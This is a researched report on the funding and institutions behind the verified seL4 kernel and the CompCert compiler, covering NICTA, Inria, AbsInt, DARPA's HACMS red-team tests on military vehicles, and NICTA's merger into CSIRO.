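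NICTA argued that it benefited the economy, but the figures behind this are weak. Williamson cites Deloitte for a gain of around $1 billion a year, with a present value of over $3 billion up to 2020. A speaker in the ACT parliament attributed a figure of $2 billion a year to Deloitte (ACT Hansard, 2013). These figures do not fit together well, since $2 billion a year would pass $3 billion within two years. Williamson also says in a footnote that the gain is a potential one from selected projects.

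He also claimed that NICTA was founding six companies for every $100 million of research funding, twenty times the Australian average. Its website reported 11 companies by May 2014, or about two for every $100 million of federal money since 2002, which is still well above the average of 0.3 he cited. None of these measures takes the proof into account. When Lundy defended NICTA in 2013, the achievements that Delimiter reported from her list included the older kernel, which she called "crash proof", but not seL4.

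Over the years, the government came to expect more private funding for NICTA. When ministers announced the second agreement, Helen Coonan, the communications minister, said she expected NICTA to be "increasingly interacting with industry" and applying its research, as IT World Canada reported. That did not commit industry to replacing the government as the main funder. In May 2014 the government decided to end NICTA's funding, and Malcolm Turnbull, by then the communications minister, said it was "always expected" that private money would play a growing role. He pointed to NICTA's rapid growth in commercial revenue. Contract revenue had grown from $3.5 million to $5 million in a year, but that was too little to replace a federal grant of more than $40 million.

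Williamson replied that making research institutes pay for themselves was a "destructive and impossible idea". He wrote that no university in the world earned more than about 5% of its income from licensing, and that NICTA's grant had allowed it to put the benefit to Australia ahead of its own income. He was asking for money, but the history of the older kernel supports him. It ran on more than 300 million devices in the year the proof was finished, and its biggest user had the right to use it for free.

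## How did Inria's permanent posts and AbsInt's licences sustain CompCert?

Inria supported CompCert mainly by employing Xavier Leroy. He already held a permanent post when he started and made the first experiments himself, whereas NICTA had to assemble a team of up to ten people to prove seL4 correct. Grants from the Agence Nationale de la Recherche (ANR), the French research agency, then brought in partners. From 2014 AbsInt sold commercial licences and did much of the work that customers in regulated industries needed.

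### Posts, teams and reviews

The French government set up Inria in 1967 under the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry. Hcéres, the state body that evaluates public research, describes it in *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2024) as a public research establishment under the ministers for research and industry. An earlier Hcéres committee, which visited in March 2019, put Inria's budget at about €230 million, several times NICTA's revenue.

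Inria recruits researchers to permanent posts and groups them in project teams. Inria (2019) describes a team as some twenty people under one leader, including PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and engineers. Inria's evaluation committee gives more detail in *Éléments de réflexion sur la stratégie scientifique d'un institut de recherche* (2021). A team works on one scientific project for about 8 to 12 years. Specialists assess the project before it starts, and international experts review the team every four years. When a team closes, its permanent researchers move to another one and keep their jobs.

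Inria's *Evaluation des équipes-projets* sets out the steps of a team's review. The team writes a summary of its work and suggests 15 outside experts. Two coordinators from the evaluation committee invite three of these experts, who each write a preliminary report. The team replies, and the experts write their final reports. Three internal bodies then give their opinions, and Inria's chief executive decides whether to extend the team or close it.

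A team that suggests its own reviewers can probably avoid hostile ones. It can also make sure that its reviewers understand Coq proofs, which members of a general panel might not. Hcéres has to approve the procedure and, according to Inria, insists that the choice of experts be independent and that their names and a summary be published. The 2019 committee praised the project teams for helping Inria adapt quickly, though it relied mainly on Inria's self-evaluation.

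This timetable suited CompCert. Four years after Leroy's first experiments, the project had a paper at a leading conference and a public release. At the same point, the seL4 team had only part of a proof. Leroy's team also developed the OCaml programming language, so reviewers would not have judged the team on CompCert alone.

Other French research bodies offer similar posts. David Monniaux, who works on verified compilers at CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, says in Kaminski's *Bringing Formal Methods to the "Average Programmer"* (2024) that he is "like a tenured professor that does not need to teach", though he chooses to teach.

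### A question from an aircraft maker

Leroy had been at Inria for about ten years when he began CompCert. He became a research fellow there in 1994 and a research director in 2000, according to the Collège de France's *Xavier Leroy*. He describes the project's origin in People of Programming Languages' *Interview with Xavier Leroy*, which accompanied a 2018 conference.

Around 2003, Xavier Leroy met Emmanuel Ledinot of Dassault Aviation, which makes fighter planes and business jets, at a conference reception. They knew each other because Dassault used Caml, the language from which OCaml developed, for some of its internal tools. Ledinot said that regulations required the company to check that its C compiler introduced no bugs. This was extremely hard because the compiler was a black box and its optimisations rearranged the code. Ledinot suggested that a formal proof might help.

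About a year later Leroy had "some free time" and modelled one optimisation, constant propagation, in Coq. Constant propagation replaces an expression with its value when the compiler can work that value out in advance. For example, if a program sets x to 3 and then y to x+1, the compiler can set y to 4.

The result looked good, so Leroy went on to a complete back end, the part of a compiler that produces code for a particular processor. It translated a very simple, untyped C-like language into PowerPC assembly code. The work took about 20,000 lines of Coq, was his first really big proof, and led to his first paper on the subject in 2006. He and some colleagues then added the remaining parts. The hardest by far was defining what C programs mean. After 20 years of programming in C, Leroy found that he knew only the part of the language he used.

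This account helps explain why sources disagree about the start date. The first experiments took place around 2004, which fits the five years of work that Leroy claimed in 2009, and the first grant came in 2005. The Collège de France records that his involvement in a start-up, Trusted Logic, ended in 2004, which may explain his free time.

Leroy does not mention money in this account. He credits a question from industry, some spare time and the interest of Inria colleagues such as Yves Bertot. But his permanent post probably mattered a lot. To win a grant in 2003, he would have had to promise a verified compiler based on one conversation. Because his salary was secure, he could try one optimisation and stop if it failed, having lost some of his own time. NICTA's one-year pilot for seL4 served the same purpose, but NICTA had to decide to pay several people.

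### Seven grants in eleven years

In 2005 ANR chose CompCert as one of 20 projects in a programme on security, embedded systems and ambient intelligence (computing built into everyday surroundings). ANR's *Edition 2005 du programme Sécurité, Systèmes embarqués & Intelligence Ambiante* lists Leroy as coordinator and gives the project's aim as formally certifying optimising compilers for critical embedded software. The partners were the Conservatoire National des Arts et Métiers, a higher-education institution in Paris, and a CNRS laboratory specialising in proofs and programs.

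Further grants followed. The table gives those from Inria's *Grants and contracts*, the list kept by Leroy's team, whose subjects were closest to CompCert.

| Grant | Years | Funder | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 2005–2008 | ANR | verified compilers |
| U3CAT | 2008–2012 | ANR | analysis and proof of critical C programs |
| Hisseo | 2008–2011 | Digiteo | floating-point arithmetic |
| ASCERT | 2009–2011 | an aerospace research foundation | high-assurance static analysers |
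| CEEC | 2011–2014 | a national fund for the digital economy | high-assurance execution environment |
| Verasco | 2012–2015 | ANR | verified static analysers and compilers |
| ADN4SE | 2012–2016 | the same national fund | embedded software with strict safety requirements |

The grants overlapped, so from 2005 to 2016 the team always had at least one project in or near this field. Only the first and Verasco were clearly about compilers. The others supported neighbouring research, some of which probably fed into CompCert. For example, the floating-point grant ended in 2011, and the July 2012 release of CompCert included a complete formal treatment of floating-point arithmetic.

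Verasco is the only grant in the table with a published amount. ANR's *Formally-verified static analyzers and compilers* lists €912,851 over 48 months from December 2011, with Leroy as coordinator and Airbus among the partners. The project's main aim was to build a verified static analyser, a tool that checks a program for possible errors without running it. The partners planned to prove the analyser correct against the same definition of C as the compiler, so that the compiler could use facts the analyser had established. They also promised to bring CompCert closer to industrial use and to study how a verified tool could qualify for use in aircraft.

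The amount was modest, at about €228,000 a year, or roughly €46,000 for each of the five partners. That would pay for about one junior researcher at each site but not the senior people as well, so the public institutions must have covered most of the senior salaries.

The money did help train people. Jacques-Henri Jourdan wrote his PhD thesis on Verasco and won a French prize for it in 2016, according to Inria's *The Gallium research team*. He is one of CompCert's seven named developers and had a job at CNRS by 2022. Training matters because few people can do this work. In a 2024 interview on the podcast ACM ByteCast, Leroy listed the time proofs take and the difficulty of hiring or training people among the main drawbacks of formal methods. The benefit, he said, was that he had spent little time debugging his compiler's output.

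### What the posts paid for

Leroy's post funded the first experiments, before there was a grant, and his leadership over two decades. He headed Gallium, the team that built most of CompCert, from 2006 to 2019, longer than an Inria team normally lasts. Its successor, Cambium, develops both OCaml and CompCert.

His post probably also paid for much of the upkeep, such as adapting the proof to each new version of Coq. A funding agency is unlikely to give a grant for such work, since it yields no new result. But without it the proof would gradually have stopped running on current versions of Coq.

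Inria had been paying even longer for the tools CompCert depends on, Coq and OCaml. Leroy's doctoral adviser, Gérard Huet, brought the language ML to France around 1980 for his research on automated reasoning, and that research led to Coq. A French version of ML became Caml, and Leroy later became the main developer of its successor, OCaml. CompCert's developers write the compiler and its proof in Coq, which translates the compiler into OCaml so that it can run.

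These tools came from the same institute as CompCert but were not ready when work on the compiler began. Sandrine Blazy, one of the developers, describes the early difficulties in Kamburjan's *On Mechanized Semantics for Verified Compilation* (2024). Coq's translation into OCaml was new and did not work on the compiler at all. Some of the principles that Coq generated for reasoning about the compiler's languages were unsuitable, so the developers had to write them by hand, which invited mistakes. Coq also lacked libraries for efficient data structures, which other people wrote later. Research on the tools continued alongside the compiler, and the team's grants included one for running proof assistants on several processors at once.

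The permanent posts covered only part of the work on CompCert. PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and engineers work on fixed terms, and Inria paid them partly from its own budget and partly from grants and contracts. Researchers' jobs also did not include answering customers' support requests or preparing documents for an aviation regulator.

### The agreement with AbsInt

By 2014 CompCert had reached "market-ready maturity", according to AbsInt's launch announcement. Under that year's agreement, AbsInt sells commercial licences, provides support and maintenance, and contributes to development. Anyone can still download the academic version, with its source code and proofs, and use it free for research, teaching or evaluation.

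AbsInt already sold tools to the same kind of customer. One of them, Astrée, proves that C programs contain no run-time errors. Leroy mentioned it in his 2024 interview as an industrial use of OCaml, with customers at Airbus and in the car industry. CompCert's theorem covers only programs without run-time errors, so a customer who first uses Astrée to show that a program has none can carry a guarantee from the source code down to the assembly code.

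Buyers get four main things besides the right to use the compiler in a product:

- Support by email, phone and video, with training included even in the free 30-day trial, according to AbsInt's *Try CompCert now*.
- Valex, a checking tool that is available only from AbsInt. CompCert's proof stops at assembly code, and ordinary programs turn that into the final executable. Valex checks their output afterwards.
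- Support for particular processors. For example, AbsInt's *CompCert release 17.10* lists code generation for PowerPC chips that mix 32-bit and 64-bit operation.
- A Qualification Support Kit, which helps a customer show a certifier that the compiler is fit for a particular use.

AbsInt worked on the kit with Solid Sands, which sells SuperTest, a test suite for C compilers. The kit covers standards for cars, industrial control, railways and aircraft. CompCert is tested despite its proof because a certifier has to be satisfied about the whole tool as the customer uses it, including its unproved parts.

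### Who buys it, and why

Most of CompCert's known users want faster code than a compiler produces with its optimisations switched off. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, claims in a flyer that CompCert's code usually runs twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC and 20% slower than GCC's code at a high optimisation level. Blazy also says that speed was the main motivation for industrial users, together with the ability to trace machine code back to its source, which certifiers require.

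Independent testing supports the claim of reliability. In 2011 John Regehr, Xuejun Yang and colleagues looked for compiler bugs using Csmith, which generates random C programs. The flyer quotes their finding that, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors.

There is little public information about CompCert's customers, but several uses are known. In *Verified compilation*, Blazy (2025) mentions emergency power generators and navigation algorithms for flight control. The generators are probably in nuclear plants, because she told Kamburjan that industry had used the compiler for nuclear plant software. In AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*, an institute at the Technical University of Munich reports that CompCert shortened the running time of its flight-control algorithms,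 which left room for additional functions. Airbus engineers worked with Leroy on using the compiler in production. In 2018, four years after the agreement, Leroy said industry had shown some interest, "but not that much yet".

The most important customer so far is the project to qualify CompCert for the new flight computer of the ATR 42/72, a regional airliner. AbsInt's announcement, published on a trade site as *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), explains the benefit. Under DO-178C, the main standard for civil aviation software, a manufacturer has to show that the executable code meets its detailed requirements and behaves robustly, which it normally does partly by testing that code. If the certifier accepts that the compiler preserves the properties of the source, the manufacturer can verify the source code instead and drop some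 of the tests. This is the first time a manufacturer has been able to claim such credit for using a compiler.

AbsInt carried out the qualification, "a huge effort" according to CompCert's site, with guidance from Airbus. The proof was necessary for the credit, but so was a lot of documentation, testing and argument with a certifier, which a company was better placed to do than a research team.

### Where the licence income goes

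AbsInt is privately held and quotes a price to each customer, and its income from CompCert does not seem to be public. It is also unclear how much of that income reaches Inria. The best available evidence of what the income pays for is the work AbsInt has done.

Two of the seven developers who received the ACM award in 2022, Michael Schmidt and Bernhard Schommer, worked at AbsInt, though Schommer also had a post at Saarland University. The licences therefore probably pay for some of the compiler's development. In the project's list of releases, however, AbsInt is credited by name for only one feature, more complete debugging information in June 2015. This is useful to manufacturers because it lets engineers follow a running program in terms of its source code, but it is not part of the theorem.

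The same list shows much new formal work since 2014. CompCert gained a verified type checker in 2015, a formal account of how separately compiled files fit together in 2016 and full 64-bit support in 2017. In 2021 the developers extended the verified part of the compiler to cover bit fields, which pack several small values into one machine word. CompCert had 14 passes in 2009, and Blazy counted 18 in 2025. The list does not credit AbsInt with any of this work, although the company's developers may have helped.

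Recent releases are mostly maintenance. The notes for CompCert 3.17 (February 2026) mention fixes to the handling of C's switch statements and of some memory accesses on 64-bit ARM processors, more compact code for RISC-V processors, and support for the newest version of Coq. For the commercial version, AbsInt's *CompCert release 25.04* lists only two new features, an option for hardware division on some ARM chips and minimal support for a 16-bit number type.

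So the licences seem to pay for upkeep, features customers request and certification evidence, while public posts and grants paid for most of the new proofs. The evidence is indirect, and AbsInt's accounts could change this conclusion. But the split makes commercial sense, because a manufacturer that has qualified one version of a compiler has little reason to pay for a new optimisation that might mean qualifying the compiler again.

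Inria avoided the problem NICTA had with Qualcomm, which paid no royalties on the older kernel. CompCert's licence requires manufacturers to pay before using the compiler commercially, no matter how widely researchers share the code.

### Does the licence keep contributors away?

The same restriction may discourage outsiders from improving CompCert. Leroy and colleagues write in a file accompanying the code that it "is not free software". A company that improved the compiler would still need a commercial licence to use the result in its own product. Open-source projects such as Linux depend heavily on companies that contribute because they can use the whole program freely. seL4 has been available on similar terms since 2014.

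CompCert has attracted more contributions than this argument would suggest. The project thanks 27 people besides its seven developers for ideas, code or feedback. In a 2025 talk, Blazy mapped projects that build on the compiler at Princeton, Yale, Imperial College London, KU Leuven, Boston College and Grenoble. Princeton's project uses CompCert's definition of C to prove properties of C programs, and CompCert's theorem carries those properties over to the compiled code. Imperial's generates hardware designs instead of machine code. In 2021 the CompCert project moved the open-source parts of its code from the GNU General Public License to the Lesser version, which makes them easier to combine with proprietary software.

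Almost all of this comes from universities and research institutes, which the licence allows to use the code for free, so it is weak evidence about companies. One firm, the French chip maker Kalray, did take part in a variant because it wanted a version of CompCert for its own processor. Verimag's *FormalProofs Projects* lists the work as a project at the Grenoble laboratory from 2018 to 2021. It ran under CIFRE, a French scheme in which a company employs a PhD student with a state subsidy.

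A fully open CompCert might have attracted more firms like Kalray, but it would have left AbsInt with less to sell, and AbsInt paid for the qualification work that finally got the compiler's proof accepted for an aircraft. A compiler for critical systems has few potential corporate contributors anyway, so on balance the licence restriction has probably done CompCert little harm.

### Few posts and modest pay

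Permanent posts helped CompCert only because a suitable person already had one. They are scarce, and they pay less than researchers can earn elsewhere. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, examined the finances of CNRS for 2013 to 2023 and found that French researchers' pay was on average not competitive with pay in comparable countries. It also found that CNRS made many exceptions to the usual recruitment competitions to attract or keep people. CNRS is separate from Inria but recruits from the same pool.

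CompCert also lost people. By 2022, according to AbsInt, two of the four winners of the 2011 French prize worked elsewhere, Zaynah Dargaye at the company Nomadic Labs and Jean-Baptiste Tristan at Boston College. Pay may not have been why either of them left. The other two, Leroy and Blazy, stayed in French public research, which was enough to keep the project going.

Security and freedom may make up for lower pay for some people, and a long proof needs only a few of them. Leroy is a good example. But relying on so few people also means that CompCert depends heavily on Leroy, who has led it from the beginning. He became a professor at the Collège de France in 2018 and does his research there in Cambium, a team it runs jointly with Inria. None of the seven developers listed Inria as an employer when they received the ACM award, though Blazy and Leroy both worked in teams that Inria shared with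 other institutions.

Inria's funding has also changed since CompCert began. In 2021, its evaluation committee welcomed a recent rise in the recruitment of young researchers, including many on open-ended contracts. To help pay for this, Inria had stopped funding PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and engineers from its basic budget. Their funding now had to come entirely from contracts, national programmes and Inria's foundation. Only about a quarter of it was open to any subject, and the rest went to national priorities such as cybersecurity, quantum computing, AI and digital health.

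The committee thought this harmful. It said that teams had normally pooled their resources and encouraged young researchers to work together for the long term, whereas the new system pushed researchers to pursue project funding individually. It also reported sharp falls in staff since 2009 in several core areas, including the one that covers computer architecture, programming languages and compilers. The committee partly represents the researchers affected, so its judgement is not neutral. Management took a more favourable view, saying in Inria's 2024 annual report that the latest Hcéres evaluation had confirmed that the institute's strategy since 2018 was relevant and well carried out.

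A researcher with Leroy's idea could probably still start at Inria today, since the first experiments needed only a salary and some spare time. To add a PhD student, the researcher would now have to win outside money or fit one of the national priorities. Verified compilers might qualify under cybersecurity, but the researcher would have to make that case early, perhaps before having much to show.

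## What did DARPA's HACMS programme pay for?

From August 2012 to April 2017, DARPA's HACMS programme funded teams that built seL4 and other verified software into drones, a helicopter and army vehicles, and another team that tried to hack into them. It funded none of the original seL4 proof.

Australian and French taxpayers had paid for the earlier work that helped persuade DARPA to fund HACMS. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to the decision because it gave the agency some confidence that the programme could succeed. All three managed HACMS at some point, so they were in a position to know. Kathleen Fisher had already named both systems when she briefed possible bidders in February 2012. In her slides, published in DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day* (2012), she also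 quoted Klein on how later projects could reuse the seL4 team's tools.

### Phases, teams and deadlines

DARPA planned HACMS as three 18-month phases and offered contracts and cooperative agreements, but no grants. It wanted five kinds of participant: companies that knew military vehicles, researchers to build tools for operating systems, others to build tools for control systems, groups to fit the pieces together, and a "red team" of professional hackers.

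DARPA divided the research groups into an air team and a ground team. The groups did not compete with each other, and DARPA did not plan to drop any of them between phases. The pressure on them came from the red team's evaluations. The researchers had to hand over working vehicles in month 17 of each phase, and the red team had to report on the vehicles' security by the end of month 18. The red team also checked that the vehicles still did their job, because a drone could be made secure by having it ignore every command.

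Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, led the air team's project, called SMACCM. Its partners were Boeing, the University of Minnesota, the software company Galois and the seL4 researchers. HRL, a corporate research laboratory, led the ground team, which included several universities and a US Army vehicle centre. The seL4 group, which was Australian, worked on both teams. It could take part because DARPA did not require tool builders to have security clearance and admitted foreign participants within the limits of export law.

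### The budget

DARPA's yearly budget requests to Congress list HACMS separately. The table combines the agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) and *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2015).

| US fiscal year | Figure given in March 2014 | Figure given in February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $16.1 million | |
| 2014 | $23.1 million | $23.9 million |
| 2015 | $29.0 million (request) | $24.0 million |
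| 2016 | | $34.5 million (request) |

The latest figures for the four years total $98 million, if Congress granted the 2016 request in full. They leave out the programme's first two months and its last seven, so HACMS probably cost around $100 million. In 2014 it received less than 1% of DARPA's budget, which the agency put at $2.8 billion.

SMACCM received $18 million over 4.5 years, according to Trustworthy Systems. An equal split would have given each of the five partners $3.6 million. At the $200,000 a person-year that Ganssle used for seL4, this would pay for 18 person-years, or four people throughout the project. This is only a rough guide to what the seL4 group received, because the real shares may have been quite different and the group also worked for the ground team.

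### From the quadcopter to the helicopter

DARPA gave each team a pair of vehicles, one open to all the researchers and one restricted. The air team's open vehicle was a hobby quadcopter that ran published software. Its restricted vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Only Boeing's engineers had access to the helicopter, so the other partners developed their tools on the quadcopter and Boeing applied them to the helicopter.

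The quadcopter's original software was a single block, so an attacker who got into any part of it controlled everything. During the first phase the air team moved the software to a more powerful processor and replaced most of the code. Galois designed Ivory, a language that generates C code free of memory errors, and rewrote the flight control and communications code in it. The seL4 group wrote eChronos, a small operating system for chips that lack the memory protection seL4 relies on. By the end of the phase the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of new code and nearly all its old functions, though only about 80% of its satellite navigation.

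seL4 joined the quadcopter in the second phase. To make the quadcopter more like the helicopter, the air team added a second computer to handle communications and flight plans, and seL4 divided this computer into two partitions. One held the critical code, including the code that talked to the ground station. The other held Linux and a camera program, both unverified. The team left them unverified on purpose, because manufacturers can rarely replace all of a system's software.

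Fisher and colleagues call this a "cyber-retrofit" and compare it to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Boeing arranged the helicopter's software in a similar way. The helicopter first flew with seL4 on 24 July 2015, according to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), and the flight tests came 18 months ahead of plan.

In the last phase, the air team added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. The team also replaced part of the helicopter's flight control with code generated from Ivory.

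### The attacks

The programme assumed that an attacker knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. Fisher and colleagues say that remote attacks matter most because one attacker can strike many vehicles at once. Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team also took part in design meetings.

| Test | What the red team had | Result | Source |
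|---|---|---|---|
| Start, all vehicles | six weeks, documents and source code | serious weaknesses in every vehicle | Fisher and colleagues |
| After phase 1, quadcopter | the same, with wireless attacks only | no break-in | Fisher and colleagues |
| After phase 2, quadcopter and helicopter | the same, then full control of the Linux partition | no remote break-in and no escape from the partition | Fisher and colleagues |
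| After phase 3, helicopter | malware loaded by a disloyal mechanic or hidden in a camera | helicopter stayed inside its permitted area | Fisher and colleagues |
| Helicopter in flight, two test pilots aboard | control of the camera partition | no escape, and the pilots noticed no difference | DARPA |

In the opening test, the red team connected to the quadcopter in mid-air, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA, but the red team got into its computers and reached flight control. Fisher and colleagues found the quadcopter's weakness unsurprising, since its maker probably cared more about making sure that somebody could always control it than about security.

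The red team also attacked from inside the Linux partition while the quadcopter was flying. It destroyed the camera program, but the aircraft kept flying normally.

DARPA says the test with two pilots took place at the end of the programme but gives no date. It was probably part of the final helicopter demonstration, which Rockwell Collins dates to 9 February 2017. DARPA presents its willingness to risk the pilots' lives as proof of its confidence, but the pilots were at the controls and could presumably have taken over if the software had failed.

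### What the teams verified

DARPA and its contractors called all the new code "high-assurance", but their proofs varied a lot in strength:

- **seL4** had its proof of functional correctness.
- **The helicopter's geofence**, and the software that detects whether it is on the ground, also had proofs of functional correctness.
- **The quadcopter's code as a whole** had a proof of memory safety. This rules out a large class of attacks, but it does not show that the aircraft flies correctly.
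- **Its message handling** had two proofs. The quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or lacks authentication, and it eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.
- **Linux and the camera program** had no proofs.

The helicopter needed proofs about the whole system as well as its parts. For the whole-system proofs, the team used AGREE, a tool that checks contracts between components. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. AGREE checks that every component's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the components that feed it, and that the contracts together imply the property the engineers want. For example, Rockwell Collins' model of the helicopter includes a guarantee that a navigation command gets through only when the ground station has the level of authority needed to fly the aircraft. Such a proof is about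 a model, so it holds for the real helicopter only if each component keeps to its contract, which someone has to show separately.

The proofs about seL4 may also not have covered the version that flew. The helicopter's kernel used virtualisation (hardware support for running a guest system such as Linux), and the quadcopter later got real-time extensions. The seL4 team added both features after 2009. Verifying the kernel with virtualisation on ARM processors was one of the SMACCM project's tasks, so that proof was probably unfinished at the time of the July 2015 flight.

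Published diagrams show different operating systems on the helicopter's flight computer. Martin's *Secure, Adaptable, Resilient, and Capable Systems (SARC)* shows VxWorks, a commercial operating system, with some of the software marked as old or only partly protected. Fisher's *Resilient, adaptable, and secure systems* (2022) shows eChronos. Martin's diagram is more detailed and names the helicopter's actual equipment, so it is probably more accurate. If so, the helicopter's flight control ran on an operating system without a proof like seL4's.

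### How much the tests show

The tests are good evidence that a verified kernel can contain an attacker who already controls part of a system. In the second phase, the red team had full knowledge of the software and six weeks to escape from the Linux partition. It started with administrator rights inside that partition, which most real attackers would have to gain first.

Some of the claims go further than the evidence. Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, who led SMACCM, said his team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). In AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*, Fisher made the narrower, more defensible claim that the systems were "provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks". The programme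 left out physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and an enemy could still jam the radio link.

Fisher and colleagues qualify this point with the example of CompCert. The Csmith tests of 2011 found some bugs in the part of CompCert that had no proof at the time and in the compiler's model of the hardware.

The tests also can't separate the effect of the proofs from that of better design. The air team replaced a hobby drone's insecure software with authenticated messages, memory-safe code and isolated partitions. A skilled team could have built much of that without proofs, and it might have resisted the red team too. DARPA compared the new vehicles with the originals, and Fisher and colleagues report no test against a well-designed system without proofs. Proofs also cover attacks that nobody tried during the six weeks, but a red team cannot test that benefit.

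The red team worked alongside the researchers, so an outside challenge was a useful check. In August 2021 DARPA let hackers at DEF CON, a security conference, attack the HACMS software. They did not succeed either, though DARPA's accounts omit how many people tried and for how long.

### What the money bought for seL4

Most of the seL4 group's work on HACMS made the kernel usable in products. The SMACCM project's final report covers two proof efforts for new versions of the kernel, one for ARM processors with virtualisation and one for 64-bit x86 processors, the kind used in most PCs and servers. The report also covers the longest time the kernel can take to respond to an event, which matters for a flight computer that must react within milliseconds.

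The group also developed CAmkES, a set of tools for building a system from separate components on top of seL4 and generating the code that connects them. By the end of HACMS the group had linked CAmkES to AADL, an industry-standard language for describing the architecture of embedded systems, so an engineer could generate much of the connecting code from an AADL description. Trustworthy Systems' *Starting 2017 off strong* (2017) reported that all four of the programme's vehicles ran on seL4: the quadcopter, the helicopter, a small army robot and a heavy transport truck.

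Some of the group's other research under the project, such as Cogent, the language for file systems, had less to do with the vehicles. The Trustworthy Systems site also lists the proof that the kernel enforces confidentiality and the proof about its machine code among the project's activities. The confidentiality proof was almost finished when HACMS began, so DARPA can have paid for at most its last few months. The machine-code proof appeared in June 2013, ten months into the programme, and DARPA may have paid for more of it. These two proofs are the closest DARPA came to funding seL4's core proofs, and both rest on the 2009 theorem.

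### Strengths and limits of a fixed term

HACMS gave the researchers a demanding customer and deadlines they could not easily move. The seL4 group praised its proof engineers for delivering "under tight time constraints". The deadlines also exposed problems that work on a kernel alone does not. Rockwell Collins lists trouble with device drivers, old code the team could not trust, memory limits when building the system image, and debugging. Without an aircraft to fly, the seL4 group would have had less reason to solve these problems.

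The demonstration was also valuable because people who cannot judge a proof can understand that hackers took over a drone and later failed to. The television programme *60 Minutes* covered HACMS in February 2015, and the US defence secretary spoke about it that September.

A programme like HACMS might not have suited the original seL4 proof. HACMS lasted 4.5 years, about as long as the 51 months of main work on seL4, but its phases would have been a problem. If the seL4 team had started on the HACMS timetable in April 2005, it would have had to deliver a working, high-assurance system in mid-2006 and again in early 2008. In July 2008 it still had no finished proof about the C code, and the kernel still contained bugs that this proof would uncover. The red team might well have found some of them. DARPA could have been patient, since it did not plan to drop anyone between phases, but a missed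 milestone would have been an obvious reason to cut the funding.

DARPA's yearly budgets added to the uncertainty. In 2014 DARPA requested $29.0 million for HACMS for the following year, but a year later it gave the figure as $24.0 million. The end date was the largest risk for the researchers. The kernel and its proofs still needed upkeep after April 2017, but HACMS no longer paid for it, and the seL4 group lost staff.

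DARPA seems to have used what it learned about licensing. In 2012 it asked bidders who relied on proprietary software to explain how the government could still reuse the results. seL4 was proprietary then, so this request may be another reason General Dynamics agreed to release it as open source in July 2014.

### Follow-up and adoption

DARPA wanted the military to adopt the tools. In the last phase, researchers studied how to apply them to ground robots, self-driving trucks, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, but only some produced a working example. Fisher and colleagues hoped that the armed services would begin to require proofs in their contracts. Companies would then have to learn to write proofs, and could use that skill on civilian products such as insulin pumps.

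Adoption has been slower than that. Fisher credits HACMS for a clause in the 2018 US defence authorisation act, but it only told the defence department to study such methods. Rockwell Collins did later win a military contract to apply them (Design World, *Rockwell Collins gets contract for improved cyber security*), and Galois started two companies that built on the work.

The seL4 group moved on to another DARPA programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE). According to Martin, a DARPA programme manager, CASE aimed to make the HACMS approach repeatable, easier to scale and possible to adopt in steps. Experts had done much of the design on HACMS by hand. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) describes tools that change a system's architecture automatically to counter a threat, generate components from specifications and build the system directly from its model. Martin's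 slides show a chain of proofs from the properties of the whole system down to the kernel, including a proof that seL4 sets up its partitions correctly when it starts.

Smaller DARPA awards also supported seL4. One paid for a centre to train developers and share example code, and another funded research into automatically repairing proofs about loops in the kernel. In earlier years, public block grants had covered both training and proof maintenance.

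In December 2023 DARPA gave HACMS its "Game Changer" award, which goes to the programme that looks most influential ten years later. Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA "Game Changer" Award* reports that Fisher, Launchbury and Richards accepted it. The award shows that DARPA still valued the programme, but it is not independent evidence of impact, because DARPA was judging its own work and Fisher was by then director of the office that had run HACMS.

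In *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, DARPA says that formal methods are available today and could secure nearly all defence systems, but it lists expertise, training time and unpolished tools as drawbacks. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 study that estimated there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide.

PROVERS, a newer DARPA programme, tries to reduce the need for experts. It funds tools that guide ordinary engineers towards software designs that are easy to prove correct, and that cut the work of repairing proofs when code changes. The Resilient Software Systems Capstone, DARPA's latest programme in this line, is meant to bring existing tools into systems the armed services already use.

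## What happened when NICTA was merged into CSIRO's Data61?

The seL4 group worked inside CSIRO for almost five years after the merger. It kept winning outside contracts, but Heiser, its founder, says it lost more than a quarter of its core staff in about a year around 2016–17, and then half of its staff by May 2021. CSIRO then disbanded the group, and UNSW, where Heiser is a professor, paid to keep the remaining researchers together.

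Heiser is the main witness to these events, and he was angry when he wrote about them. CSIRO gave its own reasons in public statements and to the Australian Senate. Its published accounts allow a partial check on his story.

### The end of the grant

In the May 2014 budget, the government kept its existing commitment to NICTA of A$84.9 million over two years but offered no funding after June 2016, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *2014-15 Federal Budget* (2014). The communications department and the Australian Research Council (ARC) were each to pay A$21.4 million in the first year and A$21.0 million in the second, Computerworld reported. The minister's office said that "in recognition of NICTA's maturity" the time was coming for it to "stand on its own feet". CSIRO also cited maturity when it dropped the seL4 group seven years later.

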